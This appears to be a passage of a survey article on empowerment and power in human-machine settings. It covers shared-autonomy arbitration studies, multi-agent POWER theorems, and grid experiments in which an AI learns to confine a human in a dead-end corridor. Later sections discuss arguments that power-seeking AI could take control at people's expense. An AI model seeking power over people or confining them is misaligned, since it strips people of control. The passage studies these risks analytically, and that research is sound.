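With the 2016 weights, the companion character will give up as much as 2.5 bits of its own empowerment to add 1 bit to the player's. Opponents likewise give up some of their own empowerment to reduce the player's. The 2018 study included a "daredevil" that chased the player with little regard for its own safety.

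| Character | Player's weight | Own weight | Most it will give up to change the player's empowerment by 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion (2016) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 bits, to raise it |
| Opponent (2018) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit, to lower it |
| Daredevil (2018) | −1.0 | 0.1 | 10 bits, to lower it |

The theory of empowerment doesn't set these rates. Guckelsberger and colleagues found the companion's weights by experiment, and van der Heiden and colleagues chose the robot's weights because they gave the best results. The study of joint empowerment simply added empowerment to the task reward, which is also a choice of weight, since empowerment's effect then depends on the size of the reward.

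Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour either. Suppose that stepping out of a doorway lowers the companion's empowerment by 2 bits and raises the player's by 1, and that with its current weights the companion steps aside. Its designers then give it new abilities that it can use only from the doorway, so stepping aside now lowers its empowerment by 3 bits. With the same weights, it will stay and block the player. A machine that becomes more capable may therefore stop giving way even though nobody has changed its objective.

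Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest two alternatives. Automated play could tune the weights for each game, though a large enough gain in one term could still outweigh a loss in another. Or the companion could put the player's empowerment first, and use the transfer term and then its own empowerment only to break ties. It would then always defer to the player, but it would also sacrifice itself for the smallest gain to the player within its lookahead, and so be unable to help later. With several players, the designer would also have to decide how much each one's empowerment counts, a fairness problem that *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) addresses.

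## A human and a machine sharing one set of controls

When a person operates a robot arm or a drone with computer assistance, the person and a program both send commands to the same device. Roboticists call this *shared autonomy*. A game companion and its player, by contrast, each move their own character. A shared device can't follow two different commands at once, so it needs an *arbitration* rule, which decides how far each command takes effect.

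Research on programs that help a person operate a device goes back to the 1960s, starting with remote-controlled arms for handling radioactive material. The person usually knows what the device should do, such as which object to pick up, while the program may be better at moving the device precisely. Designers can fix in advance how much control each has, or have control switch between them at set moments. The 2025 review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* describes both schemes, as well as blending, in which the person's and the program's commands take effect at the same time.

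### Blending by confidence

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, wrote the blending rule as

device's action = (1 − α) × U + α × P

U is the person's command, P is the program's, and α is the program's share of control, from 0 to 1. To find P, the program first infers which object the person is reaching for. Its share then rises with its confidence in that inference, which Dragan and Srinivasa calculated from distance:

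c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the inferred target, and D is the distance at which confidence drops to zero.

A person uses a joystick to move a robot hand left and right at up to 10 cm per second. A cup is 10 cm to the left of the hand and a bottle is 40 cm to the right. The program assumes that the person wants the nearest object. With D set to 50 cm, its confidence c in the cup is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8, and α equals c. If the person does want the cup but pushes the joystick only halfway, commanding 5 cm per second, the program makes up for the weak command and the hand moves left at 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 cm per second.

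If the person wants the bottle and pushes fully to the right, the hand still moves left, at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 cm per second. Once it is 5 cm from the cup, the program's confidence has risen to 0.9 and the hand moves left at 8 cm per second. By moving the hand toward the cup, the program has strengthened its own mistaken inference. Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment avoided this loop by calculating d from the position of the person's arm, so people could correct the program by reaching closer to the object they wanted.

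Empowerment may not reflect this loss of control. Without the program, the hand moves at −10, 0 or +10 cm per second when the person pushes left, lets go or pushes right. With α at 0.8 and the program heading for the cup, the velocities are −10, −8 and −6. A precise sensor can tell the three velocities apart in both cases, so the person has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment over the next step with or without the program. If the sensor detects only the hand's direction, the program reduces the person's empowerment from 1.58 bits to zero, because the hand moves left whatever the person does.

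*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a system that limits α to 0.8 so that the human always has some control. But in the example, the hand moved the wrong way when α was 0.8. When two equally strong commands conflict, the human prevails only if α is below 0.5.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested blending with eight students, who steered a robot arm towards one of two objects with their own arm movements. A "timid" version increased the program's share of control as its confidence rose but never took over completely, while an "aggressive" version took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold. The aggressive version was faster for every participant when the task was hard and the program had the right target. When the program had the wrong target, the timid version did better. Overall the aggressive version was 19.4 seconds slower, but the researchers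 had deliberately made the program wrong in half the tasks. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, estimated from the same data that the aggressive version would be more efficient overall if the program were wrong less than 16 percent of the time.

People can also make their intentions easier to infer. Dragan and colleagues trained four people to exaggerate their movements to the left or right, which raised a prediction score from 0.19 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. With a simulated robot whose joints matched a human's, another four people improved from 0.21 to 0.42. A person is less able to correct the program's inference when the device is clumsier.

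A program that uses probability instead of distance can still make a confident mistake. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) points out that one goal can look much more likely than the others and still be wrong. Suppose the program knows only about the cup and a bowl, but the person is reaching for a napkin. If someone who wanted the cup would move this way with a probability of 1 in 100, and someone who wanted the bowl with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the program becomes 99 percent sure of the cup, even though neither goal explains the movements well.

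*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) notes that averaging a safe human path and a safe robot path can produce an unsafe one. If the person steers left around a pillar and the program steers right, the averaged path hits the pillar.

### Planning for several possible goals

A program that blends commands usually picks one goal and then helps with that. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, instead had the program plan for all the possible goals at once. At each step it does the following:

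1. It updates the probability b(g) of each goal g from the person's commands so far.
2. For each action a, it estimates the cost Q(g, a) of taking that action and then completing goal g.
3. It chooses the action with the lowest average cost, Σ b(g) × Q(g, a).

The cost includes a penalty for departing from the person's command. If the cup and the bottle are equally likely targets, both some way ahead of the hand but one to the left and one to the right, moving forward lowers the cost of reaching either. The program can help with that movement immediately and leave the choice of side until the person's commands make the target clearer. Blending by distance would give no help until the hand was close to one of the objects.

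The planner can act when the goal is uncertain, but it still needs a list of possible goals. It also assumes that people don't change how they steer in response to its help.

### Overruling only bad commands

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the list of goals. Their program, the copilot, treats the person's key presses as an extra sensor reading and learns by trial and reward what each action is worth, given those key presses. It lets the person's command stand unless the command is much worse than the best available. An action is acceptable if

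Q(action) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − t) × [Q(best) − Q(worst)]

where Q is the copilot's estimate of an action's value and t is its tolerance, from 0 to 1. Among the acceptable actions, it takes the one most similar to the person's command. If the worst action is worth 0, the best is worth 100 and t is 0.6, then anything worth at least 40 is acceptable. A command worth 50 stands, and the copilot replaces one worth 30. With t at 1 every command stands, and with t at 0 the copilot always takes the action it rates highest.

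The rule ignores how much the actions differ in value. If every action is worth between 99 and 100, the same tolerance puts the threshold at 99.4, and the copilot overrules a command worth 99 even though following it would do hardly any harm.

Reddy and colleagues tested the copilot on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot couldn't see the flags. Twelve people each played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot, and every one of them landed more often and crashed less often with it. They also both landed and crashed more often than the copilot did alone. In a simulation with no pilot, the copilot crashed in about 16 percent of rounds, but because it didn't know where to land, it landed successfully in only 3 percent.

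In a smaller test, four people flew a real drone that had to land on a pad with its camera facing a chosen object. The copilot never overrode a person who was pressing a key, and it took over when they let go. People turned the drone to aim the camera and then left the landing to the copilot. Reddy and colleagues regard the evidence as mainly anecdotal because so few people took part, but the arrangement lets the person decide when to hand over control.

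### Assistance via Empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", proposed helping people without inferring their goals at all. They describe a robot that operates four doors. One is too small for the person, and two lead to the same place. A robot that infers the person's goal may open the wrong door, while one that maximises the person's empowerment opens a door to each place they could reach. The assistant's reward is

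reward = general task reward + weight × (person's estimated empowerment)

Du and colleagues first compared this with goal inference on a simulated grid. A robot could move the heavy blocks that trapped a simulated person, but it couldn't see the person's goal. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
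|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance in place of empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

Goal inference was best when the list of goals was short and correct. When it failed, the robot had put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new information, and both stayed stuck. Maximising empowerment avoided this but took more steps, because the robot cleared space the person didn't need.

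The last row is a shortcut that Du and colleagues used because calculating empowerment takes too long for a program that has to learn while a person plays. Their program simulates ten random sequences of actions from the lander's current state and calculates the variance of the lander's final positions. High variance counts as high empowerment.

Variance is a crude substitute, because gusts of wind would spread out the final positions as much as steering would. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on random disturbances being equally strong everywhere. Like joint empowerment, variance doesn't separate the person's control from the copilot's, so a copilot that kept the lander stable while ignoring the person could still earn the bonus.

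In the user study, 20 people each practised Lunar Lander for 25 rounds and then played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, without knowing how the copilots differed. One copilot was trained on the game's reward plus the empowerment bonus, and the other on the game's reward alone. Half the participants started with each. Both copilots had trained beforehand with a simulated pilot that was slow to change its actions, and both kept learning as the person played. People landed successfully in 33 percent of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17 percent with the other (p < 0.0001).

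The empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the lander, which made it easier to steer but reduced the person's control over the side thrusters. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated it 4.7 for leaving them enough control, compared with 3.6 for the other copilot, and 4.5 for often overriding useful commands, compared with 5.35. Neither difference was significant after correction for the number of questions. The evidence that the bonus improved landings is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made people feel more in control.

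The study did not test people without a copilot or with one that explicitly inferred their goals, so the comparison with goal inference relies on simulated people. A separate simulation showed that an assistant can also reduce the success rate. A pilot that often pressed the wrong key landed 11.6 percent of the time alone, 8.5 percent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 percent with the empowerment copilot.

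The result also depended on the weight of the bonus, which Du and colleagues set at 0.001 after trying values from 0.00001 to 10. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A lander on the ground can reach far fewer places than one in the air, so the pilot's goal was itself a state of low empowerment.

### Arbitration in 2025 and 2026

How a machine can accurately anticipate a person's intentions is still an open research question, according to *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026). The paper lists rules that set each party's share of control by the force the person applies, the distance to obstacles, the person's training, or trust between person and robot. It suggests the direction of the person's gaze as a further clue.

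Knowing the goal may not be enough, because a robot can be sure which block the person wants and still be bad at picking it up. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, had argued that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence both in itself and in the user. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, built a rule that uses the robot's estimate of its own ability. At each point the system generates four possible movements for the same task. If they are smooth and close together, it gives itself a high capability score k. The robot's share is then

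α = σ(5 × (c × k − 0.4) − δ)

where c is its confidence in the goal, δ is the disagreement between the two commands, from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the robot is 90 percent confident in the goal but has a capability score of only 0.2, and the commands agree, its share is 25 percent. The same rule without k would give it 92 percent.

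Twelve people used a small robot arm to sort and stack objects, some of which the robot hadn't trained on. Each method had 48 trials.

| Control method | Success rate | Average user rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 83% | 3.96 |
| Fixed equal shares | 10% | 1.23 |
| Share set by confidence in the goal | 44% | 1.95 |
| Share set by confidence in goal and capability | 92% | 3.66 |

Help based only on confidence in the goal roughly halved the success rate. The best method's advantage over the person working alone is less certain. The difference was four trials, and everyone did the unassisted condition first, so practice may have contributed. Users rated working alone slightly higher, though not significantly.

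The new rule doesn't fix a confident mistake about the goal. In the example of the cup and the bottle, suppose the robot is 90 percent confident that the cup is the goal and has a capability score of 0.9. The person pushes the other way, so δ is 1. The robot's share is still 74 percent, and the hand moves towards the cup at 4.8 cm per second.

Other recent rules give more weight to the person's resistance. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot while it learns, gives the person more control when the two commands diverge, when the robot's policy is uncertain or when the person pushes harder. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) switches control instead of blending it. It models how likely the person is to override the machine and calculates when stepping in is worthwhile. In a test of keeping a drone at a set altitude,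 this method achieved a lower cost than leaving either the person or the machine in charge throughout.

### Feeling in control

Help that improves performance may still leave people feeling less in control. Javdani and colleagues had ten people use a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with each of two kinds of assistance, their planner and ordinary blending. People were faster with the planner (p = 0.006) and gave fewer commands (p = 0.021), but felt more in control with blending. When rating whether they wanted to use each method again, they gave blending 4.9 out of 7 and the planner 4.1. On a scale from 1 (preferring blending) to 7 (preferring the planner), they averaged 2.9. With so few people, these preferences were not statistically significant. Some people who preferred the planner let it do most of the moving, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the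 planner.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports the same trade-off. More robot autonomy improved task performance but reduced people's *sense of agency*, the experience of controlling one's surroundings. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), participants rated household robots at four levels of autonomy. A robot that acted by itself largely preserved their sense of agency if they had programmed it themselves. Their ratings also depended on whether a third party helped program or operate the robot. For risky jobs, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, they more strongly preferred robots that prioritized the user's control.

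People can feel in control of a robot when they have little control over it. Some users of the aggressive blending system followed the robot's motion without realising that they weren't steering. The program had correctly predicted what they intended, so the robot moved as they wanted. They would have discovered how little control they had only if the program had gone for the wrong object.

People may also have more control than the arbitration rule gives them. In a study by Aronson and Short (2024), people used a robot to pick up a cup and succeeded even when its "assistance" steered them towards the wrong goals. In a second study, participants noticed when the assistance changed and worked out new ways of steering. A person's actual control therefore depends partly on their skill at working against the program, and α doesn't measure that skill.

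### Overriding a car's steering

In most of these systems, the program's own estimates determine how much control the person has. By contrast, under the 2008 version of UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment in road vehicles, the driver can override assisted steering at any time by deliberate action, for example to avoid an unexpected object in the road. UNECE, the UN body behind the regulation, later required that overriding a system that steers in an emergency take no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of 5 kg.

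A driver who can push that hard can override the software at any confidence level. Under the same rule, the robot hand would move right whenever the person pushed hard enough, even if the program's confidence about the cup were 100%. The driver's power to choose the direction would therefore count even under a worst-case measure of control, if the mechanism works and the driver notices in time that something is wrong.

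In May 2026, car makers and their suppliers proposed exempting a low-speed off-road function from the rule, provided the driver could override it or switch it off at any time. The rule also depends on the vehicle having a steering wheel to push, but GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, also lists a proposal for a UN session in January 2026 that would let authorities approve automated vehicles with no manual controls.

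## A human and a faster-learning AI: when one's power costs the other

The UN steering rule determines in advance who prevails when a driver and a car disagree. Most situations have no such rule, so what a person can achieve depends on what the machines around them are trying to do and how good they are at it. Some AI safety researchers expect capable AI systems to gain power at people's expense even without hostility, because power helps with almost any goal. This would follow if power were zero-sum, so that one side could gain only what the other lost. POWER, the average ability to obtain reward over many possible goals, offers a way to check whether it is, but its original definition covers only one agent.

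### POWER in a game with several players

Stavrianos (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the definition under Turner's supervision. Each player draws a goal at random, and then all of them act at once. A player's POWER is

POWER(i) = average over i's possible goals of [the most reward i can expect from any action, given the other players' policies]

The definition uses what the other players actually do, so locks that a machine never uses don't reduce a person's POWER. For the player whose POWER is being measured, the formula uses the best possible reply to the others instead of the player's own policy. Turner had first thought of power as the ability to get one's way against everyone else's best efforts, which would be a worst-case measure, but dropped that idea.

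In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. Chess is an example if a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a draw counts as a win for Black. In this case c is zero, but the players' POWER can add up to more than zero. When two beginners play, an expert who took over either side would win, so both players have the power to win, although only one of them will.

Stavrianos proved that the players' POWER always adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only in equilibrium, when nobody could do better by changing their own policy alone. The proof takes three steps:

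1. A player's best reply earns at least as much as what the player actually does, so each player's POWER is at least their actual average reward.
2. Total POWER is therefore at least the total of the actual rewards, which is always c.
3. The two totals are equal only if every player is already making a best reply, which is what equilibrium means.

In the game of matching pennies, a person and a machine each show heads or tails. The person wins 1 from the machine if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

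| How they play | Person's POWER | Machine's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Person always shows heads, machine picks at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both pick at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person shows heads 60% of the time, machine picks at random | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Person shows heads 60% of the time, machine always shows tails | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

If both always show heads, the person wins every round. The machine could also win every round by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1. If the machine starts picking at random, the person can no longer count on a match, and their POWER falls to zero. The machine's POWER stays at 1 because it depends only on what the person does. A player who improves in this way lowers the other's POWER without raising their own. When both pick at random, they are in equilibrium and their total POWER is zero.

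Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. The last two rows of the table show that this is only a tendency. When the person favours heads, the machine can raise its average winnings from 0 to 0.2 by always showing tails. But this makes the machine completely predictable, so the person could win every round, and total POWER rises from 0.2 to 1.2. The theorem applies only when neither player can improve any further, so total POWER can still rise before then.

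One reader objected that the theorem was obvious, since playing a constant-sum game better leaves the other players less room to get what they want. Turner replied that it had not been obvious beforehand. Turner had expected POWER in such games to add up to the same total however people played, and at first didn't believe the theorem. Turner also valued that the proof used the same notion of power as the earlier results on single agents. The reader partly agreed, but pointed out that the definition creates a new problem, because calculating anyone's POWER now requires knowing everyone else's strategy. Another reader disliked the implication that people have more power when everyone plays badly, and proposed measuring each player's share of the total instead. But shares always add up to the same total by definition, so they couldn't be used to test whether power itself is constant-sum.

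### A human who has stopped learning

The theorem assumes that the players' goals are completely opposed. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, the last of a series of posts, studied a human and an AI whose goals are merely unrelated. Both are simple programs that move around a grid. The AI represents a system that learns so much faster than people that they seem to stand still. The procedure is as follows:

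1. Each agent gets a random goal, which is a reward between 0 and 1 for every possible combination of the two agents' positions.
2. The human learns the best policy for its goal while the AI moves at random.
3. The human's policy is then frozen, and the AI learns the best policy for its own goal against that fixed human.
4. The program calculates how much discounted reward each agent goes on to collect from every starting position, and averages this over many pairs of goals.

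These averages are the two agents' POWERs. Harris and Suo calculate the correlation between them across all starting positions. A correlation of −1 would mean that positions that are better for one agent are always worse for the other, and a correlation of +1 would mean that both agents rank the positions the same way.

When the human and the AI had unrelated goals on a three-by-three grid, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5. The human had the most POWER when it was in the centre, where it had the most moves, and the AI was in a corner, where it had the fewest, so the AI's freedom of movement reduced the human's POWER. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was, apparently because the AI had learned to exploit the human's fixed policy.

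Harris and Suo next gave the two agents identical goals in some draws and unrelated goals in the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWERs reached zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2, meaning that their goals were identical in about one draw out of five. Harris and Suo note that this threshold depends strongly on how they mixed the two cases.

When the human and the AI always had identical goals, the human benefited from the AI's options. The human's POWER was 0.9139 when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner, and 0.9206 when the positions were reversed. The human therefore benefited slightly more from the AI's freedom than from its own. That makes sense in this set-up, since the AI had adapted to the human and could make better use of a good position for both of them.

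The researchers then moved the agents to a maze of 31 cells and again gave them unrelated goals. They compared short-sighted agents (a discount factor of 0.1) with far-sighted ones (0.99), first letting them pass through each other and then barring them from occupying the same cell.

| Correlation between the two POWERs | Agents can pass through each other | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
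| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents were less opposed when they could block each other, because both did worse when they stood next to each other and so both had reason to keep apart. In one example without blocking, the human had a POWER of 0.680 when the AI was beside it in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was further away at a junction. With blocking, these values fell to 0.640 and 0.651, so the human was better off with the AI at the junction.

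For far-sighted agents, blocking made the opposition worse. The AI's POWER was highest when it was two steps away from being able to shut the human in a dead-end corridor, where the human's POWER was low. This pattern appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above 0.9. Nobody had given the AI a goal of confining the human. The pattern probably arose because the AI's rewards depended on where the human stood, and the AI could plan more easily when the human couldn't leave the corridor.

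### How much the grids can show

Harris and Suo explain that even when the agents can pass through each other, each changes the other's rewards by moving, because every reward depends on both agents' positions. If each agent cared only about its own position and they could still pass through each other, neither would affect the other, and the correlation between their POWERs would be exactly zero. The −0.5 figure therefore applies only to agents that care about what the other is doing but want unrelated things from it. People and AI systems that use the same land, electricity or institutions may well be in that situation, but the experiment assumes this and doesn't test it.

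The human also never adapts to the AI. Harris and Suo measure what the human gets from its old policy, whereas Stavrianos measures what a player could get from the best reply. In matching pennies, if a person always shows heads and the machine has learned to show tails, the person's POWER is −1 by Harris and Suo's method and 1 by Stavrianos's, because a person who noticed what the machine was doing could switch to tails. Harris has said the set-up models the limit in which AI learns vastly faster than people, and is less useful for the period before that. In early tests, a human that had learned alongside an AI with a fixed, predictable policy was easier to exploit than one that had learned alongside random moves.

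The researchers acknowledge that correlation is a crude measure of whether goals agree. Suppose a person scores 100 outcomes from 0 to 99, and an AI gives them the same scores, except that it gives 100 to the outcome the person likes least. The correlation between their goals is about 0.94, yet a capable AI would aim for the person's worst outcome.

A negative correlation between the human's and the AI's POWER also doesn't show that the AI's presence has made the human worse off. If the human has a POWER of 0.8 in one position and 0.7 in another, and the AI has 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation is −1. But if the human would have had only 0.5 in either position without the AI, the human is better off with the AI in both, which the correlation doesn't measure.

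Harris and Suo call their results existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and reported only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They also drew all rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, while real rewards are often sparse, with a few outcomes worth far more than the rest. Turner has since added a more general warning to Stavrianos's post that it is a mistake to think of training rewards as specifying an AI's goals.

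### When both sides can gain

Political theorists have long argued about whether power is zero-sum. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read, 2011) traces the zero-sum view from Thucydides to present-day scholars of international relations such as John Mearsheimer, who holds that states seek power at one another's expense. Thomas Hobbes described rivals whose equal powers cancel out, but he defined a person's power in general as their present means to obtain some future good, which doesn't require anyone else to lose. Read argues that Hobbes expected power to be zero-sum where goods are scarce and people lack trust and enforceable law, which implies that it might not be zero-sum in other circumstances.

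A person and a machine can also both gain POWER at once. If they share a four-room house, each cares only about which room it occupies, and neither gets in the other's way, each has a POWER of 4/5. If the machine builds four more rooms that both can use, each has a POWER of 8/9. The conservation law of directed information likewise allowed both sides to gain influence until they approached a limit, and in this example the machine has raised the limit.

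*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar argument on a larger scale. The paper argues that a power-seeking AI will tend towards taking control on Earth if it can operate only there. If it had a realistic prospect of operating independently in space, cooperating with people might be the faster way to become more capable. The argument's weakness is that this reason to cooperate applies mainly during a start-up phase, while the AI is becoming less dependent on infrastructure that people control. Once it no longer needs that infrastructure, it has much less reason to go on cooperating.

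A trade that benefits both sides today can leave one of them weaker later. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes an economy of two people and an AI. For each coin she spends, the first person gets a benefit of 100 from the AI but only 5 from the second person. The second person gets 80 from the AI and 100 from the first person. The AI spends all its coins on itself. In one equilibrium, the two people buy only from each other, despite the AI's better offer to the first person, because they can earn back the coins they spend with each other but not the coins they spend with the AI. If each purchase takes one step, the first person does better buying from the second person only if her discount factor is above about 0.975. If she were less patient, she would buy from the AI and end up with no coins to spend.

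The AI may also have no use for anything people sell. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) describes an equilibrium between two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans in which the AI agents buy nothing from the humans. Both models show that a more productive trading partner doesn't automatically leave people with more power, though neither shows that real economies will work this way.

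### Shared goals and the ability to cooperate

Stavrianos suspected that players with identical rewards would have as much total POWER as if everyone did exactly what each player wanted. But that also requires coordination. Suppose a person and a machine are both rewarded for ending up in the same room, and each picks one of two rooms by tossing a coin. They meet half the time, and neither can improve on that alone, so each has a POWER of 1/2. If they could agree on a room, each would have a POWER of 1.

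Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate these two requirements. In a *delegation game*, each person (the principal) hands over all decisions to their own AI agent, and the agents then deal with one another. The outcome for the principals depends on four things, each of which the researchers measure on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What it captures |
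|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's |
| Individual capability | How much of the reward within its reach an agent obtains, given what the others do |
| Collective alignment | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another's |
| Collective capability | How well the agents avoid the losses that come from each pursuing its own interest |

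In their example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway, worth 6, or a beachfront road, worth 2. If both take the same route, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront road. Each car gets more from the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they took different routes, they would get 6 and 2, an average of 4. If each could somehow have the motorway to itself, the average would be 6.

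The gap between 6 and 4 comes from conflict, since the cars are competing for an empty motorway that only one can have. The gap between 4 and 3 comes from a failure to cooperate, and nobody gains what the cars lose. If the cars took turns on the motorway, both would be better off over time. Similarly, if a person has less power after AI systems arrive, measuring only that person's power won't show whether they lost it to an AI or because the systems got in each other's way.

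Sourbut and colleagues proved that perfect control isn't enough to prevent such losses. They constructed games in which every agent wants exactly what its principal wants and makes no individual mistakes, yet the only equilibrium loses almost all the welfare the principals could have had. They also proved an upper limit on the principals' loss. This limit rises with misalignment between principals and agents, with the agents' individual mistakes and with their failure to cooperate. It includes a further term because agents may give the principals' interests different weights from the ones used to judge the outcome.

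The researchers simulated randomly generated games with about ten outcomes, varying one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure, and alignment affected it more than capability did. The researchers attribute this partly to how easily agents can coordinate in such small games.

Harris and Suo varied only how well the agents' goals matched. Their AI always played as well as possible against the human, and their human never improved. Delegation games allow each of these factors to change separately, but only the agents can act. The principals may get the best possible outcome without being able to do anything to bring it about, so the model measures how well people fare, not how much power they have.

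### Does seeking POWER mean taking it from others?

Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open is best for most goals, and conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems don't support this conjecture. An agent can seek POWER to help people or save whales, so to show that an AI would disempower people, one has to say something about its goals. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

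The constant-sum theorem can't be used to answer this objection, because it assumes opposed goals. The grid experiments are more relevant, since the AI's options left the human worse off even though their goals were unrelated. However, the experiments average over randomly drawn goals, so they are open to Thorstad's further criticism that, even if most possible goals would lead to harm, this is little evidence about an AI whose training has steered it towards particular ones. If a goal correlation of 0.2 were enough to remove the conflict, ordinary training might well achieve that correlation. But this would not be very reassuring, as the example of the AI that wants the person's worst outcome shows.

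Thorstad also shows how easily a designer could inflate POWER. Suppose the designer replaces an AI's single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. By the logic of the theorems, most goals would then favour entering the network and staying there. A person's POWER could be inflated in the same way. If a machine moved someone from a four-room house into a block of 99 identical cupboards, and the calculation gave each cupboard its own random reward, their POWER would rise from 4/5 to 99/100. Some apparent gains for both sides could be inflated like this.

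*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the claim that Thorstad attacks. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that lets it do everything the alternative does and more. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases no general ranking of options by power can predict what the agent will do. The result may therefore be of little use for predicting how an AI would behave in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power involves risk and sacrifice. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power (the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty), because such power would suit almost any goal.

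Tarsney leaves open when power is zero-sum. It has to be when an AI can guarantee any outcome whatever people do, at least in the worst-case sense of power that Turner set aside, because people then can't guarantee any outcome that the AI opposes. Their POWER by Stavrianos's definition could still be high, since an AI that shared their goals might give them everything they wanted.

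## An assistant that helps its user and hinders a bystander

The human in the grid experiments lost power to an AI that had its own goals. An assistant whose only goal is to serve its user can also reduce other people's power, because helping one person may change what another can do. Yang and colleagues call the other person a *bystander*, someone the assistant affects but doesn't serve. In their example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which unintentionally makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work.

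The project's results became less encouraging over time. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), an abstract for the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, described extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. In November 2025, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, by the same three researchers, reported that protecting the bystander left the user worse off. A later revision, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a theorem, a larger set of test environments and a fourth author, Claire Jie Zhang.

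### Measuring the bystander's loss

*Bystander disempowerment* is the amount of effective empowerment that a bystander loses because a trained assistant is present instead of a reference assistant:

disempowerment = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the expected discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment at each step. The user and the bystander follow the same rules in both cases, so any difference in J is due to the assistant. If the result is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

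Suppose the bystander lives in the four-room house and chooses evenly among the open rooms. They have 2 bits of empowerment at each step when every door is open and 1 bit when two rooms are locked. With a reference assistant that locks no doors, they have 10 bits over five steps, ignoring discounting. If the trained assistant locks two rooms for the last three steps, they have 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 bits, so it has disempowered them by 3 bits.

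### When trade-offs add up to disempowerment

Many of an assistant's actions help the user without hurting anyone. A *local trade-off action* is one that, compared with what the reference assistant would do from the same situation, adds at least δ_U to the user's future empowerment and takes at least δ_B from the bystander's. Yang and colleagues add up how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions than the reference assistant would, and call the total η. Their theorem states that the assistant disempowers the bystander if

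η × δ_B > ε

where ε is the most that the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does. For example, if the assistant makes four extra trade-offs and each costs the bystander at least half a bit, the bystander loses at least 2 bits. If their other gains come to no more than 1.5 bits, they are worse off overall.

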